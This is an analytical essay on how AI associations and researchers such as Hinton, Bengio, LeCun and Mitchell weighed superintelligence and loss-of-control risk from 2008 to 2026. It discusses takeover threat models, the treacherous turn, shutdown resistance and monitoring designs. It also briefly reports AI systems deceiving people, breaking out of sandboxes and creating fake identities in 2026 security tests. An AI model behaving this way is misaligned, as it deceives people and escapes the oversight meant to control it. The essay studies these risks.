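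Marcus gave no evidence that investors were responding to the warnings. He could make a better argument from the fact that some of the people who feared AI went on to build it. Garrison Lovely, who interviewed Bengio for Obsolete, wrote that several times someone had worried about the risks, decided that somebody would build the technology anyway, and set out to build it first. Musk helped to found OpenAI in 2015 partly because he feared what others would do with AI, and the founders of Anthropic left OpenAI partly over safety. Others would probably have built similar systems, but without the warnings these two companies might not exist in their present form. If so, any harm their products do now is partly a result of the fear of extinction, even if that fear never distracted anyone.

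## What professional AI bodies said officially, 2015 to 2021

The dismissals so far came mostly from individuals speaking for themselves. A statement from a professional association could be better evidence of what the field believed, if the association itself stood behind it. Three associations matter most here. AAAI, whose fellows Etzioni polled, is the main scientific society for AI research. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) covers all of computer science and gives the Turing Award. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) has over 400,000 members and writes technical standards.

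The publications of professional AI bodies vary widely in authority. When ACM's governing council adopts a code of ethics, the code binds ACM's members. A president of AAAI who signs an article speaks for himself, though the title gives his words extra weight. A commissioned study presents the conclusions of the people on its panel. Office-holders and panels, rather than governing councils, made the best-known statements about superintelligence in these years.

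### AAAI's panel of 2008 and 2009

Eric Horvitz set the precedent in 2008 when, as president of AAAI, he convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI asked the panel to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties" about that future and to consider whether research needed guidelines. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 people, including Andrew Ng, Oren Etzioni and Thomas Dietterich. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California.

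In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. The members still wanted research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems. Some also wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion, so that technical work could show how likely one was. Yet the subgroup on these questions suggested reassuring the public by telling them about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes".

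The chairs chose Asilomar partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the safety of recombinant DNA. But they stressed that the biologists had faced sudden advances and a moratorium on research, while AI scientists said they found their own progress rather disappointing. Slow progress was a sensible reason for calm in 2009, but it would no longer apply if progress sped up. In *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for the 2015 Puerto Rico conference, Selman recalled that the panel had seen "no high urgency for immediate action". He reported a change of sentiment since then among "a good fraction of AI researchers", mainly because machine perception was starting to work.

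### The two presidents' article

Dietterich was AAAI's president when newspapers reported Hawking's and Musk's warnings. He and Horvitz, who had signed the January 2015 open letter, replied that month on the blog of the Computing Community Consortium, a group that promotes long-range computing research. In *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) they wrote that it was natural for new technologies to "generate new anxieties". A longer version appeared in October in Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery.

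In *Rise of Concerns about AI*, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) took a much milder position than Ng. They judged the risk of losing control of machine intelligence to be "very small and far in the future", but wrote that computer scientists "must continue to investigate" it. They also called for deeper study of how superintelligence might lead to even a temporary loss of control, and for new safety practices if researchers found a significant risk.

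Dietterich and Horvitz's technical objection was that an intelligence explosion ran counter to what computer scientists understood about computational complexity, the study of how much computing a problem needs as it grows. If each extra point of intelligence on an invented scale took twice as much computing to design as the one before, a machine with a thousand times more computing would gain only about ten points. But nobody had shown that designing better AI is a problem of this kind. Complexity results often concern exact answers to the hardest cases, while neural networks find good answers to typical ones. Such results also don't show that the limit is near human ability. Dietterich and Horvitz acknowledged that nobody had explored the question deeply in formal work, and that machines that improved their own design might still make "significant jumps in competencies".

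In "Rise of Concerns about AI" (2015), Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz wanted researchers to concentrate on five nearer-term risks: software bugs, cyberattacks, systems that take instructions too literally, confusion when control passes between people and machines, and the effects of automation on jobs and wealth. Their concern about literal instructions resembles Stuart Russell's. They gave the example of a self-driving car that might drive at 125 miles an hour if told to reach the airport as quickly as possible. They wrote that many stories of out-of-control superintelligence were variations on this theme, and that a system must therefore reason about what people intend and ask them when necessary. They added that a system in charge of weapons or financial markets could be dangerous without being particularly intelligent.

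The magazine ran this as a viewpoint, and the two men wrote throughout about what "we believe". Some readers might still have taken it for AAAI's position because both men gave their AAAI titles.

### "No cause for concern" in 2016

Horvitz also founded the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, a Stanford University project that commissions a report about every five years. *One-Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014), his proposal for the project, listed eighteen topics, including loss of control of AI systems. He asked whether loss of control was possible, how it might happen and how people could make it less likely. He thought studies could reduce anxiety, either by showing that the feared outcomes were infeasible or by suggesting ways to prevent them.

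The committee that oversees AI100 asked the first panel how AI might affect a typical North American city by 2030. The panel's seventeen members included Etzioni and Rodney Brooks. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) covered subjects such as transport, health care and education, but it also found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It said that nobody had built machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" or was likely to in the near future.

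Almost everyone could accept the word "imminent". Russell accepted it when a reporter asked him, and Bostrom had not claimed that a breakthrough was near. The panel went much further in its overview, writing that no race of superhuman robots was "on the horizon or probably even possible". This was the closest any of these bodies came to outright denial. The overview gives no argument for the claim, and Max Tegmark told the same reporter that some AI researchers thought it too pessimistic about the technology.

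Like Etzioni, the panel also worried about the effects of alarm. It wrote that if society approached AI mainly with fear and suspicion, the resulting mistakes would slow AI's development or "drive it underground", which would impede work on making it safe.

Grosz and Stone, two leaders of the project, wrote in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that the panel had deliberately given little weight to positions it considered too optimistic or too pessimistic. The panel drafted its sections in a single day at a conference in February 2016, then revised them over the following months. The report is therefore good evidence of what seventeen well-informed people found plausible, but not that they examined Bostrom's argument carefully. Grosz and Stone added that a general-purpose AI "remains science fiction", because driving a car and folding laundry need very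 different algorithms. Two years later, GPT-3 could do many different language tasks with a single network, but not physical tasks such as folding laundry.

In October 2016 the White House published its own report on preparing for AI, which relied on the views of the profession. The White House agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away. It concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", although it also supported research on longer-term challenges. According to Grosz and Stone, the AI100 report helped to shape the White House workshops and the resulting reports. The government's agreement with the experts was therefore not an independent assessment of the risk.

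### IEEE's chapter on superintelligence

The opposite view appeared in December 2016 under the name of a larger association, IEEE, in *Ethically Aligned Design*. The document collected recommendations from over a hundred experts, working in committees, and included a chapter on general AI and superintelligence. The committee that wrote the chapter accepted much of Bostrom's reasoning. It cited his instrumental convergence thesis as a reason for concern about very capable systems, and quoted with approval his principle that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity.

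The committee's main practical claim was that adding safety later might be difficult. Its example was the programming language C, whose designers marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length. This saved memory but left programs open to attacks that write past the space set aside for the text. Such attacks were still among the most damaging in computing decades later. The committee thought the designers might have avoided the flaw if they had considered security early.

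This answers "plenty of time" better than the asteroid analogy does, because it shows how an early design choice can become hard to reverse. The comparison is limited, though, because the world has survived C's flaw by repairing one program after another, and Bostrom feared a failure that nobody would have a chance to repair.

The recommendations were unusually specific:

- Developers should build systems that let their operators shut them down or modify them, and that do not resist.
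- They should make systems "safe by design" and treat sandboxes and monitors as backups. A system that wants to manipulate its operators but has no means of doing so would fail this test.
- Companies should set up review boards and agree in advance on events that trigger a special review, such as a system that greatly exceeds expectations or rapidly improves itself.
- Researchers should share safety work openly, but weigh the risks before they publish other results.

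The break-ins during security tests in 2026 support the committee's advice not to rely on the sandbox first.

The chapter is weak evidence of what engineers believed. IEEE issued the document as a draft for public discussion, and the committee's chairs worked at organizations that were already worried about the risk, Malo Bourgon at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Richard Mallah at the Future of Life Institute. The editors left the chapter out of the first full edition of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* in 2019 "for timing reasons", along with chapters on autonomous weapons and extended reality. They wrote that the missing chapters might appear once IEEE had reviewed and accepted them. The edition also carried a notice that its contents did not necessarily reflect IEEE's official position. The initiative had more influence on nearer-term problems, and IEEE began standards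 projects on subjects such as transparency, algorithmic bias and children's data.

### Codes, principles and a roadmap

The more official a document was, the less it discussed superintelligence. In January 2017 ACM's US policy council approved seven principles for algorithms, including explanation, a way for people to challenge decisions, and auditable records. ACM's European policy committee endorsed them that May. The principles dealt with harm from automated decisions that companies and governments were already making, much as Kate Crawford had wanted, and did not discuss superintelligence.

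The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence published ethical guidelines for its members in February 2017. It asked them to remove threats to human safety and accept responsibility for keeping AI under control. Unusually, the last article requires AI itself to follow the guidelines if it is to become a member, or something like a member, of society. The organization evidently took the idea of highly autonomous machines seriously, but it did not say how likely such machines were to escape control.

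Participants at a Future of Life Institute conference at Asilomar in January 2017 used much bolder language. They agreed on 23 principles, each supported by at least 90 per cent of them. One reads, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities", which is hard to reconcile with the AI100 panel's remark about superhuman robots. Another is that efforts to reduce existential risks should be in proportion to their expected impact. Many leading researchers signed, but the organisers had chosen whom to invite, and no professional association had adopted the principles.

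In June 2018, ACM's council revised its code of ethics, which calls for "extraordinary care" over the risks of machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, computing professionals must reassess it often as it evolves in use, or else not deploy it. The rule was probably meant for ordinary software, but it would be strict if applied to the machine in Bostrom's treacherous turn, which behaves well until it is strong enough not to. The rule would not cover everything Bostrom feared, because a system can do damage before anyone deploys it.

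AAAI and the Computing Community Consortium looked furthest ahead, in *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US*, published in August 2019. Yolanda Gil and Bart Selman, AAAI's president and president-elect, led the work. The roadmap's three research priorities were integrating the separate abilities of AI systems, improving their interaction with people, and developing learning systems that can detect their own limits. Progress on the last might well make advanced AI safer, but it did not make controlling a superintelligence a priority in its own right. Gil and Selman referred readers to AI100 for the state of the art in AI.

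### AI100's second report

By 2021 the tone at AI100 had changed. Michael Littman, who had warned in 2015 against letting fear guide research, chaired a new panel that published *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021). The panel began its chapter on dangers, *SQ10. What are the most pressing dangers of AI?* (2021), by writing that as AI systems become more capable and more deeply embedded in society, "the implications of losing meaningful control over them become more concerning". It then mentioned research on making systems depend less on explicit objectives, which are easy to get wrong, and cited a progress report from Russell's centre at Berkeley.

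The panel gave these points two sentences. It briefly mentioned machines that spy and kill, then devoted the rest of the chapter to dangers "at present", such as biased policing software, disinformation and medical systems that serve black patients badly. It also criticised treating AI as a cure for every social problem. Critics of extinction talk had asked for roughly this order of priorities, but the panel no longer dismissed the longer-term worry.

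The change does not show that anyone had been persuaded, because only one person, Julie Shah of MIT, served on both study panels. The later panel also had more members who studied law, ethics and society, and a different assignment.

### Denial, research and silence

| Statement | Kind of document | Position on superintelligence or loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Horvitz and Selman, 2009 | Panel chairs' summary | Unlikely, but worth some research |
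| Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015 | Article by office-holders | Very small and distant risk that needs study |
| AI100, 2016 | Commissioned study | Not imminent; superhuman robots probably impossible |
| IEEE, 2016 | Committee's draft | Serious enough to need safety work early |
| ACM's principles, 2017 | Policy committees' statement | Silent |
| Japanese society's guidelines, 2017 | Official guidelines | Members must keep AI under control |
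| ACM's code, 2018 | Official code | General rule on unpredictable systems |
| AAAI and consortium roadmap, 2019 | Commissioned study | Not among the research priorities |
| AI100, 2021 | Commissioned study | A growing concern, covered briefly |

None of the official documents in the table takes a position on whether superintelligence threatens humanity, so neither sceptics of the risk nor the profession's critics could fairly claim official support. An association whose members disagree has a reason to avoid the question, so its silence is weak evidence of what they think.

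The unofficial statements also count for less than the same number of independent statements would, because the same people wrote or commissioned many of them. Horvitz was involved in the 2009 panel, the 2015 article and the founding of AI100. Nine of the 24 people on AI100's first study panel and the committee overseeing it had served on the 2009 panel. A reader who found the same reassurance in several places was therefore partly hearing from one circle of colleagues. The strongest warning, IEEE's, came from an equally small circle on the other side of the debate.

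### AAAI and ACM since 2023

In April 2023, two weeks after the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to pause, 19 current and former leaders of AAAI, including Horvitz, published a letter. They listed errors, bias, loss of privacy, misuse and effects on jobs as concerns, and called for wide cooperation on responsible development. They did not mention extinction or ask for a pause. Like the 2015 article, the letter was a statement by office-holders.

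ACM's language changed more. In June 2023 its Technology Policy Council issued principles for generative AI, which produces text and images. The council wrote that such systems could cause "significant or even catastrophic harm" and that high-risk systems should not operate without adequate safeguards, including human oversight. It did not say whether catastrophic harm included a loss of control.

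The leaders of AI100 also changed how they described AI. Horvitz, Peter Stone and two colleagues wrote in *Now, Later, and Lasting* (2024) that the coming decades might be a turning point comparable to the industrial revolution. IEEE's committee had made the same comparison in 2016, when Stone's panel described AI as a set of specialised tools.

AAAI returned to the subject in March 2025 with another presidential panel, led by Francesca Rossi, who had debated the coffee robot with Russell in 2019. The panel surveyed researchers and wrote a chapter on ethics and safety, in which it concluded that rapid progress had made the risks more urgent and that the technical and regulatory means to deal with them did not yet exist. Horvitz's panel had wanted to explain to the public why scientists were comfortable, but Rossi's panel offered no such reassurance. AAAI again published the conclusions as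 the panel's work and not as its own position.

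## Researchers who withdrew their dismissals

The professional associations mostly avoided the question, but Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most respected researchers, answered it publicly in the first half of 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release. Both said they had been wrong about how soon machines might surpass people. Bengio, who had held more reasons than Hinton for not worrying, gave those up too.

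### What Hinton believed before 2023

Hinton resigned from Google in spring 2023 so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. Popular Science's *'Godfather of AI' quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* quotes his old view of when machines might become smarter than people: "I thought it was 30 to 50 years or even longer away." He said he obviously no longer thought that. Fortune (2023) quotes him saying, "I have suddenly switched my views".

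For most of his career he had expected an even longer wait. Hinton saw neural networks as a project that might succeed a century later, after his death, Rothman (2023) reports in the New Yorker profile *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*. When Hinton watched *The Terminator* in the 1980s, he was pleased that someone thought neural networks had promise, and it didn't bother him that the one in the film destroys the world.

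Hinton could forecast a distant date without dismissing the risk, and his other recorded remarks from the period are gloomy. At the 2015 Royal Society meeting where he gave the 2070 date, he told Bostrom, "I am in the camp that is hopeless". He expected political systems to use AI "to terrorize people". When Bostrom asked why he did the research, he said that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". According to Khatchadourian, Bostrom had complained earlier that day about people who think controlling AI is hopeless and people who think the problem will solve itself, because both views imply that nobody needs to make an effort now. Hinton may have been placing himself in the first group.

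"Dismissal" is therefore the wrong word for Hinton's view, at least on this evidence. He never said the danger was unreal, and he doubted that people could control a more intelligent machine, but he carried on building neural networks. He later remembered being more optimistic. In a November 2026 lecture in Toronto, reported by Shivaune Field (2026) in *'Sock puppets'*, he said that he and his peers had always assumed it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than people. The 2015 remarks are better evidence of what he thought in 2015, because a reporter wrote them down at the time. Both accounts could still be true, since he may have assumed one thing while working and admitted another when asked.

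### Copies that share what they learn

Hinton changed his mind partly because of his own research. In his last few years at Google he tried to design chips that would work more like a brain, with the weights built into the physical connections. He hoped they might run on 30 watts instead of a megawatt. But nobody could copy the weights from one such chip to another, so each chip would have to learn for itself and would lose its knowledge when somebody took it apart. Hinton called this "mortal computing". He came to think, regretfully, that ordinary digital networks might be more powerful because they don't have this limitation.

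The weights of a digital network are numbers in a file. Engineers can load the same file onto ten thousand computers and give each computer different text to learn from. Each copy of the network calculates how to change the weights based on its text. The computers then average these changes, and every copy applies the average, so each copy also learns from text that only the others processed. For example, if one copy calculates that a weight should rise by 0.03 and another calculates 0.01, both raise it by 0.02. Averaging works because the copies are identical, so each weight has the same function in all of them.

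Brains can't share knowledge by copying their connections, because no two brains have the same ones. People have to put what they know into words, and *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio's essay from August 2023, gives the speed of speech as 39 bits per second. Suppose a network has a trillion weights of 16 bits each. Sending them all at that speed would take about 13,000 years, while a link carrying 100 billion bits per second would take less than three minutes. The network and the link are hypothetical, and the comparison may overstate the machines' advantage, since much of what is in the weights may be redundant. But even if only one bit in a million mattered, saying those bits aloud would take almost five days.

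The argument weakens Ng's point that machines need far more examples than people do, because a slow learner can still learn a great deal if thousands of copies study at once. Bengio also took from Hinton the conclusion that a machine with only the principles of human intelligence would automatically become superhuman, because it would have these advantages too.

It doesn't follow that such a machine would try to take control, or that it will exist soon. The copies of a 2023 chatbot also shared much less than one might infer from the argument. Engineers finished training the model before releasing it, so a copy talking to one user did not learn from the copies talking to others.

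Hinton had also asked ChatGPT to explain a joke he had made up, "Fox News is an oxy moron". After he pointed out the space in the last word, ChatGPT connected it with the drug OxyContin, which astonished him. He argued that a system can't become really good at predicting the next word without understanding what people are saying. A single explained joke is weak support for this, and Brooks had warned in 2015 against inferring competence from this sort of performance. Hinton's argument about copies does not depend on it.

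### The arguments Bengio had accepted

Bengio dismissed the risk more mildly than Ng. Even in the 2016 interview where he called machines "dumb", he thought it important to consider the eventual consequences of AI. In his 2023 essay, he wrote that from 1986 he had treated his research as pure science and hardly thought about misuse, because the results seemed so far from human abilities. He called this "wrong and short-sighted".

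He had also read a draft of *Human Compatible*, Russell's 2019 book about controlling advanced AI, and understood the opposing argument "intellectually" but did not absorb what it meant for his own career. He was glad that other people studied safety, and he kept trying to give neural networks the capacity for slow, deliberate reasoning, which psychologists call system 2.

The essay and Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, also from 2023, show what happened to each of his earlier beliefs.

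| What Bengio believed before 2023 | What he wrote in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Human-level AI is decades to centuries away | Probably 5 to 20 years |
| Current systems are too incompetent to feel like a threat | They have largely mastered language, and people can cheaply turn them into agents |
| Human-level AI will work so differently that nobody can design safety measures yet | It may well be a large neural network with better reasoning, and some measures would suit any design |
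| Deep learning lacks some fundamental pieces | Still true, but researchers might supply them within a few years |
| AI will bring great benefits long before it is dangerous | The benefits are real but do not make up for a possible catastrophe |

The third belief is close to Ng's claim that nobody could do useful work yet. In the FAQ, an imaginary sceptic asks whether anyone could have written rules for aircraft safety before the Wright brothers flew. Bengio replies, "I used to think exactly like this", but says that AI, with over 100 million people using ChatGPT, is now well past the Wright brothers' stage. He adds that governments can license and audit a dangerous technology, and require companies to report on it, without knowing exactly what form it will take.

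### ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the new forecast

When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, its command of language impressed him more than its mistakes did. GPT-4, released the following March, was visibly better at reasoning. As far as he could tell, OpenAI had kept the basic design and used more computing power and longer training or better data. He had published papers on what such systems lacked, so their progress without it was strong evidence against his view.

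Bengio had also spent over two years on a training method that he thought might close the remaining gap. He cut his forecast for human-level AI from "decades to centuries" to 5 to 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence. The FAQ gives the same range for superhuman AI with 95 per cent confidence, and describes his old range as 20 to 100 years. These were evidently rough judgements rather than calculated results. The new range runs from 2028 to 2043, so nobody can check it yet.

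The sceptic in the FAQ objects that researchers often overcome one obstacle only to find another. Bengio answers "Very true", but says his concern doesn't depend on larger models being enough, because nobody can tell whether another major obstacle exists, and companies are spending billions of dollars to find out.

Bengio then read more of the research on AI safety and concluded that "we do not yet know how to make an AI agent controllable". His new forecast had already led him to believe that the machines might be close, which would matter much less if somebody knew how to control them. He now believed that nobody did, and that there might not be centuries left to learn how.

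He did not claim that catastrophe was certain. The FAQ asks readers for four probabilities, assuming no major change in regulation:

- *A*: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company can afford.
- *B*: if so, someone will deliberately tell one to do something catastrophic.
- *C*: if *A* holds, someone will give one instructions that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
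- *D*: if *B* or *C* happens, existing defences will still protect people.

The risk is then *A* × [1 − (1 − *B*) × (1 − *C*)] × (1 − *D*). The bracketed part is the chance that at least one of *B* and *C* happens, if they are independent. With invented values of 50 per cent for *A*, *B* and *C* and 90 per cent for *D*, the risk is 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.1, or 3.75 per cent. Someone who accepts the other values but gives the defences a 99.9 per cent chance of working gets a risk a hundred times smaller. A sceptic can therefore accept Bengio's new dates and still reject his alarm, but has to be very confident in the defences. LeCun had expressed that kind of confidence to Bengio in 2019.

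Bengio's formula also includes people who use AI to cause a catastrophe on purpose, whom Ng left out of his estimate of one in ten million.

### Self-image and motivated reasoning

Bengio thought that evidence alone did not explain why he had been slow to worry. He wrote that most people want to see themselves as good, and that researchers find it painful to think their life's work might be destructive, so they may brush the thought aside or look for reassuring arguments. He mentioned his 20-month-old grandchild, and said that on some days he wished he could brush the thoughts away again.

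Bengio was blunter three years later in an open letter to AI researchers, *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026). He wrote that he had "minimized the arguments" of colleagues who thought they were building something unsafe, and had fallen into "the trap of motivated reasoning". He used to tell himself that if the risks were real, they were remote and others would find solutions in time.

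He may be judging his former self too harshly. Many people with no career to protect also thought in 2016 that human-level AI was far away, and they had good reasons, given the systems of the time. His motives might explain why he did not examine Russell's argument more closely, but they don't show that the opposing arguments were bad.

People can also explain worry about superintelligence psychologically. Jaron Lanier, a researcher at Microsoft, told Khatchadourian in 2015 that the debate was "really about religion", with people using an end-of-days story to cope with the human condition. Hinton gave a psychological explanation for the opposite view in 2023, when he told Rothman that doubts about AI's potential often came from an unjustified faith that humans are special. Both explanations may be true of some people, but neither is a reason to raise or lower the probability that a superintelligence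 would escape control.

In his essay, Bengio said that his own thinking was probably still biased, and asked people with strong views on either side to examine what lay behind their certainty. He also argued that caution in science means avoiding claims that the evidence can't yet support, while caution in making decisions may mean preparing for a danger before anyone can prove it is real. On this view, researchers who refused to predict disaster could be good scientists and still give governments bad advice.

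Hinton has been less troubled by his part in developing AI. He told the New York Times in 2023 that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse", that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. By November he was telling interviewers he had no regrets. Two years later he said that his absence might have delayed things by "a week or two" (Zhao 2025, *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*).

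### Their views in late 2026

Hinton currently estimates a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction within the next few decades. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said in September 2026 that this estimate was "not grounded on science" and that all Hinton's predictions had been wrong. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports Hinton's reply that nobody would board a bus with a 10 per cent chance of crashing. The reply explains why such a risk would be intolerable, but it doesn't address Huang's objection that the estimate lacks a scientific basis.

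Hinton's account of the danger has become more precise. In September he discussed an AI asked to reduce carbon dioxide, an example similar to the one Ng had used to test GPT-4. Ma (2026) reports in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* that Hinton expects only a moderately intelligent system to decide to get rid of people. He thinks a really smart one would realise that nobody meant this, but might still take control from people because that was the best way to get things done. Hinton thus accepts Ng's conclusion that a capable system can interpret an instruction sensibly, and bases his case on instrumental convergence rather than on misunderstood instructions.

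His proposed remedy also has roots in 2015. He told Khatchadourian then that he doubted people could control a superior intelligence, but he allowed one exception, that a baby can control its mother because of "biological hardwiring". A decade later he proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts. Nobody knows how to do that, and in Rothman's profile he said much the same about preventing an AI from wanting control. He says regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes, and he wants independent tests of new models but has not asked for research to stop.

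Bengio has gone further and founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build an alternative. It launched in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant. In September 2026 Canada and Germany together gave it 300 million Canadian dollars (about US$216 million), according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). That is a large sum for a non-profit, but Anthropic's share sale two months later raised about 375 times as much.

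LawZero wants to build an AI that makes judgements but does not pursue goals by acting in the world. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) describes it as a system to "watch, judge, and block" other models, and says LawZero has published a formal safety case for it. If the design works, the system would have no reason to disable an off switch, because it would have no task for a shutdown to interrupt. Etzioni assumed in 2014 that intelligent machines would be like this by default, but Bengio thinks people will have to build them that way deliberately. Critics doubt that the approach is technically sound enough, and think it may arrive too late to matter because the leading companies are moving so fast.

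Bengio is now both more alarmed and more hopeful. He told AFP in September that humanity was "losing control" of AI. In his October letter he wrote that he had "never been more confident" that AI could stay under human control, because he believes LawZero has found a path to that goal. He says LawZero lacks time and people, and he urged employees who put safety first to leave the leading companies. His confidence deserves the same scrutiny as his earlier calm, since he is raising money and recruiting staff for LawZero.

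The letter also says that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable". In 2019 Bengio attributed roughly this position to Russell and placed himself somewhere between Russell and LeCun. Taken literally, the statement would rule out LawZero's own system unless Bengio could prove that the system carried no risk.

### Less famous researchers

Two Turing Award winners don't represent the whole field, and it is hard to find other researchers who have explained a change of mind in nearly as much detail as Bengio. This is only weak evidence that few have changed their minds, because most researchers never dismissed the risk in public and so had nothing to withdraw, and journalists have little reason to write about a little-known researcher's change of mind.

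Signing the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI does not show that a researcher had withdrawn an earlier dismissal. Ian Goodfellow signed it, for example, but his earlier work on adversarial examples had not dismissed the risk.

A change in forecasts is easier to document. In Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, an introduction to interviews from late 2025, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner said people in AI had long expected human-level systems to take many decades, and now mostly expected them within a few years to 20 years. Bengio's revision was similar. However, most of the worried people interviewed for the article had slightly lengthened their forecasts over the previous year.

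Surveys by Katja Grace's team suggest that many researchers changed their minds about timing without becoming more afraid. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast dates moved much closer, but the median probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome did not change. Each survey reports aggregate results for a different group of respondents, so individual changes of opinion could have cancelled out.

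At least one less famous researcher has reversed in the opposite direction from Bengio, who withdrew arguments against worrying about superintelligence. In 2024, Alexander Turner withdrew an argument for worrying that was based on his own power-seeking theorems.

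## Researchers who softened or reaffirmed their dismissals

Bengio gave up his reasons for not worrying about superintelligence, and then began to worry about it. Several of his colleagues still see no need to worry, but now give different reasons. He met two of them in Toronto in June 2023, a few months after changing his mind.

### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023, at the Munk Debates, a Canadian public debate series, Bengio and Max Tegmark argued for the motion that AI research and development "poses an existential threat", and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it. Earlier that month, LeCun had called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous", according to Taylor's *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (2023). Mitchell had already debated nearly the same question with Stuart Russell, according to *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021),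 a notice from CHAI, Russell's centre at Berkeley.

The Hub (2023), a Canadian news site, interviewed all four before the debate. Bengio worried mainly that machines smarter than people would become easy to obtain, and he thought it almost certain that somebody malicious or misguided would then give one catastrophic instructions. Tegmark argued that people could lose control even if nobody was malicious and the machines did as they were told. Companies, armies and governments that let AI make their decisions would outcompete those that didn't, until people controlled nothing and the economy no longer needed them.

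LeCun called safety "just another engineering problem". He said nobody could yet explain how to make human-level AI safe because nobody had invented it, and he compared asking for an explanation to asking in 1930 how to make turbojets safe. He expected engineers to start with systems much less intelligent than people and improve them gradually. If they couldn't make the result safe, he said, they wouldn't build it. He cited the nuclear-powered cars and rockets of the 1950s, which people abandoned as too dangerous. He also said nobody would want dangerous machines, so there was no incentive to build them.

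That last claim holds for dangers to the buyer but is weaker for dangers to everyone else, since people keep buying coal power even though it harms others. Nuclear cars were also easy to give up because petrol cars already worked, while a company that stops developing AI leaves a very large market to its rivals.

LeCun argued that good people would have more powerful AI than malicious users because they were more numerous and better funded. He gave the example of social media companies, which use AI to take down terrorist propaganda. A propaganda filter is still useful if it misses one post in a hundred, but a defence against engineered viruses with the same failure rate may not be.

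Mitchell said that current systems had "no agency of their own". She accepted that AI could magnify disinformation and bias or disrupt economies, but she did not consider these threats existential, because she thought society had layers of protective institutions and technologies. She found only one route to extinction plausible, malicious use, and doubted that AI would make it much easier.

Mitchell also objected to exaggerated reporting. The New York Times had reported that GPT-4 hired a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a test that separates people from machines, and lied to the worker about why. She found that a person had suggested hiring a worker and had typed everything in, and that GPT-4 could not access the web. Her correction was useful, but it applied to a 2023 system. Claude Mythos 5 did have internet access when it created its fake identities in the British security tests of 2026.

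The two sceptics, LeCun and Mitchell, disagreed about a good deal. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023) includes a table of the four positions, in which LeCun accepts that superintelligence is possible in the foreseeable future and Mitchell denies it. Von Wendt sided with Bengio and Tegmark and admitted to being "heavily biased", but the same difference appears in the interviews. Either sceptic could still be right, and the motion fails even if only one of them is. But someone who found both convincing had not yet decided whether superintelligence was far away or merely controllable.

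### What the votes show

Before the debate, 67 per cent of the audience supported the motion and 33 per cent opposed it, and 92 per cent said they might change their minds. The voting system then failed, so the organisers asked for the final votes by email. They first announced a result of 61 to 39. Von Wendt's post gives the later tally as 64 to 36, and Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell.

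A notice from Munk Debates (2023) said that only 3 per cent of the audience had changed their opinions. But the majority's fall from 67 to 64 per cent was a net change, and more people could have switched. If a tenth of each side had switched, 6.7 points would have left the majority and 3.3 would have joined it, leaving 63.6 per cent, which rounds to 64. The majority would have shrunk simply because a tenth of the larger side is more people than a tenth of the smaller one.

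Nobody knows how many people replied by email, and those who did may not have been typical. The motion also didn't specify a probability, so two people who both put the risk at 1 per cent could have voted on opposite sides. The votes provide no evidence about AI and little about which pair argued better, but they are decent evidence that neither pair moved the audience very far.

### LeCun's shorter forecasts

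In 2015 LeCun said people should think about an AI uprising even if it was very far away. By 2023 he seemed to think human-level AI was closer. Tegmark told The Hub that LeCun had shortened his forecasts "a bit", and Bengio counted LeCun among the experts who thought machines smarter than people could arrive in a few years.

Those descriptions come from his opponents, but his own later estimate agrees with them. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports on a talk in which he said human-level AI could arrive within 5 to 10 years, probably through a different design from current language models. Counting from 2025, that means 2030 to 2035, which is within Bengio's range of 2028 to 2043, and the two men now disagree mostly about control.

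A shorter forecast ought to make a sceptic somewhat more worried even if nothing else changes. Suppose someone gives superintelligence a 10 per cent chance of arriving within 50 years and a 1 per cent chance of escaping control if it does. The risk is 0.1 per cent. If the first figure rises to 80 per cent and the second stays the same, the risk is 0.8 per cent. To keep the total where it was, the sceptic has to become eight times more confident about control. (These figures are invented.)

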